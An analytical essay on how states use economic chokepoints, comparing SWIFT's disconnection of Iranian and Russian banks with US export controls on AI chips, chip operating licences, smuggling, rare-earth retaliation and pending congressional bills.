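Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee approved a provision that would let the US government sanction SWIFT itself. Congress had not yet passed the provision when the EU, which had its own worries about the nuclear programme, forbade SWIFT to serve the Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them on 17 March, calling the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" in its notice.

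Iran's economy shrank by 5.8% in 2012, the year SWIFT disconnected many of its banks. *SWIFT Sanctions* (Dubowitz 2018), a memo for a Washington think tank that campaigned for the disconnection, quotes this figure from an article. Sanctions on Iranian oil also tightened that year, so the figure doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing access to SWIFT. Iran's foreign minister made reconnecting the banks a priority in the nuclear talks, and SWIFT restored many of them after the EU took them off its sanctions list in January 2016.

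President Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018, and the Treasury gave SWIFT until 4 November to remove the banks again. This time European governments objected. The EU extended its *blocking statute*, a law forbidding European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, to cover the new ones. SWIFT therefore risked penalties in Europe if it obeyed Washington, as Niepelt points out in *SWIFT's Response to the U.S. Iran Sanctions Threat*. France, Germany and Britain lobbied the US Treasury to spare SWIFT, but on 5 November it suspended some of the Iranian banks anyway. It did not mention any American threat and said only that it was protecting the "stability and integrity of the global financial system", according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

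### How one state overrode the owners

The United States could not have produced this result by voting. Eight of the twelve central banks overseeing SWIFT in 2018 were in the EU, counting the European Central Bank, and SWIFT was governed by European law. But the American statute based on the Senate's language let the Treasury sanction individual SWIFT officials or the banks represented on its board. Dubowitz explains that a threat to shut down the whole cooperative would have been hard to believe, because American banks need SWIFT too. A threat to a director's own bank was more believable because carrying it out would leave the network running. That bank would have to risk its access to dollars for the sake of Iranian competitors.

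SWIFT could resist weaker pressure. In 2014 it faced calls to disconnect Israeli and Russian institutions, and SWIFT (2014) replied that it would not do so on its own "as a result of political pressure". No American statute threatened its directors' banks over Israel or Russia, but in 2018 one did over Iran, and SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks without any European order.

In March 2017 SWIFT dropped the last North Korean banks on its network, although EU sanctions did not cover them at the time, and the European Commission called the decision a commercial matter. SWIFT's rules let it remove a user whose conduct departs from "generally accepted business conduct principles", a clause broad enough to let an institution give in to a government without admitting it.

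Russia's case was simpler because Europe and America agreed. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect a list of Russian banks. The first list left out Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because Europe still needed to pay for Russian energy. The EU added Sberbank in June. Russia's central bank belonged to the SWIFT Oversight Forum, a wider group of central banks, but the forum only shares information and could not protect it. The EU extended its list in March and July 2025. The July law also banned European companies from all transactions with the listed banks, so they could not arrange the same payments by other means.

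### Europe's detour

France, Germany and the United Kingdom responded to the 2018 sanctions by founding a company, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), in January 2019. It was meant to let European companies trade with Iran without moving money across Iran's border. Suppose a German company sells €500,000 of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian grocer buys €500,000 of Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would arrange for the grocer to pay the German company, and a partner company in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the pistachio grower.

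The method works only if trade flows in both directions. European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled its waivers, and after that Iran owed Europe much more than Europe owed Iran. INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for about €500,000 of medicine. Its shareholders, by then ten governments, voted in March 2023 to dissolve it.

The European governments that owned INSTEX and outside observers disagreed about why it failed. The UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), a joint statement with France and Germany, says European exporters wanted to use the company but Iran approved only one deal and blocked the rest. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* puts most of the blame on Europe. Its writer, who co-wrote the first public proposal for such a company, says finance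 ministries and central banks were often unwilling to help blunt American sanctions, and governments never gave INSTEX enough euros to cover the trade imbalance. Both accounts are plausible, since Iran had little reason to cooperate with a scheme that couldn't pay for its oil.

INSTEX also didn't address exporters' main fear, which was American penalties. Companies that used it could still face them, because any contact with the American financial system might prompt an investigation, according to GTR's *Europe-Iran trade vehicle completes first transaction*. By then, exporters of medicine could instead use a Swiss channel for humanitarian goods that operated with the US Treasury's approval.

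### China's alternative

China has done better, though its system serves a different currency. The People's Bank of China launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System in October 2015 to clear and settle international payments in yuan. In 2024 it handled 175 trillion yuan ($24.5 trillion), 43% more than the year before (Light, 2025, *Turning Chinese*). FXC Intelligence (2026) reports that the daily average reached a record 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) in March 2026, up 20% on a year earlier, then fell to 674 billion ($99 billion) in its figures to May.

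CHIPS, the main private system for clearing dollars, handles close to $2 trillion a day, so CIPS carries between 5% and 7% as much. CIPS also has a narrower reach, with 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants at the end of 2025 (Zhou, 2026, *Cross-border payment system gains more ground on surging global demand*). Many banks have sent their CIPS payment instructions over SWIFT, which leaves those payments exposed to the same two powers.

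Sanctions don't account for all of this growth. Zhou, writing in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that multinationals want to reduce their currency risk and manage their cash better, and China would have wanted a modern system for its own currency in any case. But CIPS gives banks an alternative if American pressure increases. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025) describes an expansion that brought in foreign direct participants covering Africa, the Middle East, Central Asia and Singapore for the first time. A bank that moves there replaces its dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, which could watch or block payments on CIPS as Washington does with dollars.

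### Payments stop at once, chips keep working

A bank needs its SWIFT connection every day, so SWIFT's refusal of service took effect within hours of the deadline on 17 March 2012. Cutting off chip sales takes longer to have an effect, because a country can keep using the chips it has already bought.

Suppose a country owns 10% of the world's AI chips when a sales ban begins, and everyone else's stock doubles each year. The country's share falls to 5.3% after one year, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three. Apart from breakdowns, it still has every chip it started with and can repeat any training run it could do before. A sales ban can therefore hold back a competitor over several years, but it cannot stop a dangerous project that already has its hardware. Because the effect builds up over time, the target also has years to develop a substitute, whereas Iran's banks had about two days before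 they were cut off.

An operating licence would make using chips more like making payments, because the owner would need new permission every few days or weeks. Rented computing already depends on continuing permission.

| What the customer depends on | When a refusal takes effect | What the customer keeps | What the key holder can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment messages and dollar clearing | At once | Money held outside the system | Who paid whom, when and how much |
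| Chips bought outright | Gradually, as rivals buy newer ones | Every chip already delivered | Who first bought the chips |
| Rented cloud computing | At once | Data and models already copied elsewhere | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses |
| Chips with an operating licence | When the current licence runs out | Hardware that can no longer do its main work | How much computing each chip has permission to do, and perhaps where it is |

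Expiring chip licences let the key holder quickly cut off chips that buyers already have. The key holder can also restore access quickly, as SWIFT did when it reconnected Iran's banks, which helps if the cutoff was a mistake. But buyers lose the security of ownership, because a dispute can shut down their whole data centre instead of only blocking their next purchase. That gives them a strong reason to look for another supplier before any dispute begins.

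### How fast others build around a chokepoint

Farrell and Newman warned that the more a state exploits its position, the more others will try to escape it. The history of payment systems suggests that escape can be slow. Fourteen years after Iran was first removed from SWIFT, disconnection is still a serious penalty, INSTEX is gone and CIPS remains small beside the dollar systems. In 2018, Dubowitz could fairly say that the warnings of a rival to SWIFT had not come true.

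That record is probably too reassuring for anyone planning to control chips. A new payment system is useless until other banks join it, so each bank waits for the rest. An advanced chip is much harder to make than a payment system, but a country that makes one can use it immediately, without persuading anyone abroad to switch. Software slows the change because most AI programmers write for Nvidia's chips, though a government can order its own companies to move. Farrell and Newman already wrote in 2019 that an American decision to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers had led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chip makers.

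A chokepoint also depends on market share. Fishman argues that even a market leader needs a near monopoly to have control. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85%. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute, which also counts the chips that Google and Amazon supply, is well below that. On Epoch AI's figure, Nvidia already gives Washington less complete control than the dollar does. Washington's authority over Google and Amazon makes up part of the difference, but it would not extend to a foreign rival.

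### What the key holder sees

An authority that issues operating licences would need to know which chips belong to whom before it could refuse the right ones, so it would be hard to block anyone without also watching, whereas the United States could watch the internet without being able to block it. SWIFT kept records to run its messaging service, and the Treasury used them for intelligence without telling the people in them. A government could misuse a register of chips in the same way, for instance to learn which foreign companies were expanding. The law creating the register could forbid other uses, and outsiders could check compliance more easily than they could check a secret subpoena.

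A licence register would reveal less than a payment record, which names both parties to a deal. The register would show how much computing someone was allowed to do, but not the purpose. Schemes that also inspect the work would remove that privacy. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would require developers to submit their code and training data for medium-sized runs.

Blocking an operator also deprives the key holder of information about it. Iranian companies that could no longer use banks turned to *hawala*, an informal money transfer system that SWIFT's records do not cover. Similarly, a developer that had lost its licences might move to smuggled or foreign chips that send no requests to anyone. An authority that wants to keep watching a suspicious operator may therefore prefer not to cut it off, and the public could not tell that decision from negligence.

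### Whether shared keys would hold

A chip scheme could limit its key holders more tightly than SWIFT's rules limited its management. SWIFT's staff could disconnect a bank once management had decided to, whereas no single holder could shut down a chip that required several signatures. But the Treasury's threat would have worked even if SWIFT had required several signatures, since the banks on its board all needed dollars and one government could frighten most of them at once.

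Holders would be harder to intimidate if they did not depend on one country for money, chips or defence. Governments could resist pressure better than commercial banks, but the experience of INSTEX suggests that even large allied governments hesitate. They publicly condemned the American sanctions, while officials in their finance ministries resisted efforts to get around them. A rule that lets any one state's signature keep a chip running would have suited Iran in 2018 if a European government had been willing to sign every month under American pressure.

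SWIFT's experience is also a reason not to give key holders broad discretion to exclude customers for misconduct. If holders could refuse only on narrow grounds and had to publish which one they used, a coerced refusal would at least be visible. Coerced refusals might still happen, because a holder facing ruin can publish a false reason.

### When others hold the chokepoints

For about two decades Washington could use these powers with little fear that other countries would do the same to it. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 article by Farrell and Newman, argues that this period has ended and that the United States now has to defend itself against countries with chokepoints of their own. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American car and weapons makers need, and won concessions on tariffs and some proposed export controls, according to the Council on Foreign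 Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*.

The United States is exposed in AI as well. Its chip designers depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch lithography machines, and those suppliers use materials that China refines. The threat of retaliation could discourage Washington from switching off a foreign country's chips over a trade quarrel more reliably than any treaty clause could. The same threat would also make Washington hesitate if a Chinese laboratory were running something dangerous on American chips, because Beijing could respond to a shutdown by stopping rare earth shipments.

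## Does control over AI chips weaken as it is used?

Whoever controls a key technology gains something immediately by restricting access, but also gives those it hurts a reason to develop alternatives. In 1998, for example, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for missiles and fighter jets. A former congressman who voted for the change writes in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026) that foreign manufacturers then built a supply chain without American parts and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites. Congress did not loosen the rule until 2013. The former congressman expects new limits on chip sales to backfire in the same way.

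Controls on AI chips should be harder to escape than controls on satellites were. European companies already knew how to build satellites in 1998, but no company can mass-produce the most advanced chips without ASML's machines.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with connections between chips slow enough to stay just under the limits. Commerce restricted the H800 a year later, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. Meanwhile, the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on chip-making machines.

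The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025, reversed it within months, and in December agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200 (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for a ban to push China into making its own. A rule issued in January let Commerce approve H200 sales to China case by case, up to half the number sold in the United States. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

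The Chinese government was also trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. The figures below therefore show the combined effect of American controls, American reversals and Chinese industrial policy, which nobody can cleanly separate.

### Chinese chips against Nvidia's

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, according to IDC figures cited in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). Nvidia's share was 55% for all of 2025, although Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* (2026) warns against comparing a half-year directly with a full year.

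The Nvidia figure is puzzling because the company said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. IDC did not identify the products it counted or say whether they included smuggled ones. Less advanced chips and resellers' old stock could also explain part of the difference.

IDC's chip counts don't account for performance, but Khawam's figures allow a rough correction. He writes that the January rule could have let China buy nearly 900,000 chips of H200 strength, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That implies domestic output equivalent to about 450,000 H200s a year, or 225,000 in six months. IDC's five largest Chinese suppliers shipped about 940,000 chips in six months, so the average chip would have roughly a quarter of an H200's performance. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the production forecast may have been too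 low and some Chinese chips contain parts made abroad.

Other estimates suggest America's lead over China in computing power is growing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without American chip exports to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could cut that to 1.2 times. McGuire and the institute both opposed the sales, but some Chinese scientists are also pessimistic about China's prospects. At a summit in January, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the shortage of computing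 power.

Huawei's market share in China can rise while the country falls further behind, because part of the rise comes from Nvidia selling less there. The control has already weakened from the point of view of Nvidia's shareholders, but it still works for an official who wants to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have. Whether it keeps working depends heavily on what Washington allows Nvidia to sell.

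### Smuggled and rented chips

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s. On the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. At about $30,000 each, the smuggling case involved some 5,000 chips, a small part of the estimated 140,000 that smugglers took to China in 2024. Those 140,000 chips were under 1% of the world's current AI compute, but about 30% of what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

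Investigations can also move slowly when the suspect is a valued customer. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a *New York Times* report that Lau and colleagues cite. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November this year it put Megaspeed and six other companies on the *Entity List*, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology.

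Chinese companies could avoid smuggling by renting chips in other countries. Commerce issued a rule against this on 16 November, effective three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, citing TechCrunch.

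That many chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months. A customer might also rent slightly less than the limit from each of several companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads, so the customer could not lawfully combine the rented chips for one large training run, but could still run many smaller jobs.

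The rule also reaches chips that are already abroad. A foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully needs permission if it later starts serving restricted customers above the limit. Commerce is claiming some of the continuing control that an operating licence would give it, but it has no lock on the chips themselves. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future purchases. That threat matters less to an operator that has all the chips it wants, or can switch to Chinese chips for its next data centre, than to one that needs more American chips.

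Washington has had to widen the control to keep it working. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although US-headquartered companies can qualify for an exception. It also formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to much of the world but which Commerce never enforced. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that needed licences before these five were added. Each added country's government now has a reason to want another supplier that it did not have before.

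### Rare earths and the H20

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them, and some car factories soon ran short. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the restriction in early July, after the two governments had agreed to resume rare earth shipments. When the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the magnet deal.

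China went further on 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. China's new rules would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign products made with its technology. Each side then agreed to suspend its measure for a year. China had therefore twice used its own chokepoint to get the United States to give up part of its control over chips and their makers. Other countries could also replace China's rare earths, since they have their own deposits, but building refineries takes years.

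China also used the American debate about kill switches. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after H20 sales became possible again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and five days later Nvidia published a post denying that its chips had any. The government then told Chinese companies not to buy H20s. Khawam thinks the security concern was probably less important than protecting domestic chip makers and pressing for better American chips.

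If he is right, the Chip Security Act, which was only a bill at the time, gave Beijing a convenient reason to do what it already wanted to do. A government could still raise the same objection sincerely, and buyers in other countries may find it harder to dismiss once tracking is law. The incident also counts against Sacks's theory, because selling to China did not stop it from trying to replace Nvidia. When the administration allowed H200 sales, Beijing again told technology companies to pause their orders, and later approved some purchases while reportedly requiring buyers to take domestic chips as well.

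### What chip controls cannot reach

Export controls cannot take back a published model. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which by recent estimates are about four months behind the best closed ones. One of these companies, DeepSeek, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but V3 still shows how much a skilled team could do with chips the rules then allowed.

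Falling compute needs also weaken the controls. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute needs. At that rate, a Chinese developer with a tenth of an American rival's computing power could match the rival's present model in about two years without buying another chip, as long as it kept up with improved methods. The American company would use those methods too and would probably still be ahead. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for much longer than they can keep any particular ability out of reach. That may satisfy an official worried about economic competition, but if the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the controls would only delay that risk.

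Four months is much shorter than the two years in this example. Leading Chinese companies may have more computing power than the national totals suggest, through rented and smuggled chips, or may learn from American models by distillation. The estimate also covers only released models, not those American companies keep to themselves. Whatever the reason, a large gap in chips has so far produced a much smaller gap in published models. The shortage probably matters more for running those models, since serving millions of users takes many chips however little the model cost to train.

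### What CoCom achieved

The longest test of technology controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty, only what its members called a gentlemen's agreement. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the limits on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was assessing his own programme, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

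*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, casts doubt on how well such controls work, even though CoCom lasted 45 years. It finds that controls began as selective but kept expanding, partly because almost any advanced civilian technology has military uses, and that wider controls gave allies more reason to cheat. In the 1980s, American analysts noticed that Soviet submarine propellers had become much quieter, and investigators then learned that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets milling machines. The study attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies can use such technology well, and Huawei recovered from American sanctions partly by developing its own products.

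CoCom is still evidence that allies can maintain a common policy for decades, and that a leaky policy may extend a technological lead by a few years. Its members shared a strong fear of the Soviet Union, an advantage that today's controls lack because few of those countries fear China as much. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each of its 42 members, including Russia, decide what to export. The United States has therefore dealt with the Netherlands and Japan separately.

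### Congress as a second key holder

Congress is about to vote on whether to make the controls harder to loosen. Besides the Chip Security Act, the defence bill, which has not yet passed, contains two other export measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

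The Commerce Department can currently approve a chip sale without asking Congress. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2. It would require Commerce to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing chips like the H200 for China, Russia, Iran or other countries of concern, and Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution. Commerce would have to refuse every application for Blackwell chips or anything stronger, with no waiver. The ban would also cover any chip that went on the market after 1 January 2026 and reached the lower threshold, to stop Nvidia from designing another H20.

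Congress would also be able to block H200 sales, but only with difficulty. A sale would go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against it, and the president could veto that resolution. Democrats will have 56 senators from January, and they would need 67 votes to override a veto if everyone voted. Congress has had the same power over arms sales for decades. Its members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has ever blocked a sale. Khawam says the real influence comes from an informal step beforehand. When a committee leader objects to an arms sale, the State Department usually does not send the formal notice until they have settled the matter. Commerce might not do the same for chip sales.

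The outright ban would have more effect, because the president could no longer use the strongest chips as a bargaining chip. Washington could not have offered Blackwells in the rare-earth talks if the law had forbidden their sale. The controls would last longer, but American negotiators would have less to offer when China next retaliated. The bill would also let Congress stop a sale that the president wanted, but it would not help a buyer whose licence the president refused for political reasons.

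Reports differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Eastland reports a block of at least 18 months. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but Commerce can change the technical thresholds after a minimum period. The January version worked that way, with a minimum of 24 months. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the White House added the provisions on overseas data centres, although Trump had not endorsed the three bills.

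### Pressing the allies

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues introduced it in April, would have the administration ask allied governments to stop selling the most important chipmaking machines to China. These would include the deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines that ASML still sells there, which are the generation before EUV. Allies would also have to refuse sales and maintenance to plants belonging to Huawei, SMIC and several other Chinese firms.

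If an ally had not complied within 150 days, the United States would apply the controls to that ally's companies itself. It would claim jurisdiction over machines with any American content or with chips made using American technology. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a government already taking concrete steps. If Trump signs the defence bill this month and the April deadlines survive, the Netherlands and Japan will have until about the end of May, or August with the extension. Chinese factories can stockpile machines in the meantime, and the bill requires officials to report what they have done to prevent this.

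The sponsors argue in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the controls should fall equally on American and allied companies. Otherwise, American toolmakers would lose sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could pick up. But ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so a policy made in Washington would cost the Dutch considerable revenue. This kind of pressure strained CoCom, and it gives allies a reason to remove American parts from their machines, as the satellite makers did.

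The bill also has no provision for checking whether a chokepoint still exists. It covers machines that no country of concern could make well enough, or in large enough numbers, on the day the bill becomes law. If China learned to make one of them in 2029, the control would stay in place. Allied companies would then be giving up sales to protect an advantage that no longer existed, and CoCom's experience suggests that this is when they would be most tempted to cheat. The April draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would at least end the yearly reviews of the list after five years, though this would not in itself end the controls.

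### Which leverage lasts

Control over EUV machines looks the most durable. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China, and a replacement would require a chain of specialised suppliers. But this control depends on Dutch consent, some of which is at risk from pressure over older machines. Control over finished chips will probably limit China's computing power for several more years, but it is already weaker as a way to keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia. Control over rented chips lasts only as long as cloud companies abroad need the next generation of American chips.

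Chip controls give the least lasting protection when they are meant to block a particular dangerous ability, because better methods and open-weight models can deliver that ability to people who never needed a licence. A government using them for this purpose would do better to treat them as a delay of a few years and decide in advance how to use that time.

How much leverage remains also depends on what the key holder uses it for. Washington has used chip controls to slow China's military, to bargain over magnets and to raise money through a 25% tariff, and each purpose gave Beijing another reason to find substitutes. The Match Act's negotiators seem to have seen the value of not using all of Washington's leverage. An earlier version would have barred ASML's engineers from maintaining machines already in restricted Chinese factories. Eastland reports that the company would now need American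 permission. Chinese factories would still have to plan for a refusal, but as long as Washington allowed the maintenance, they would have less need to learn to manage without ASML.
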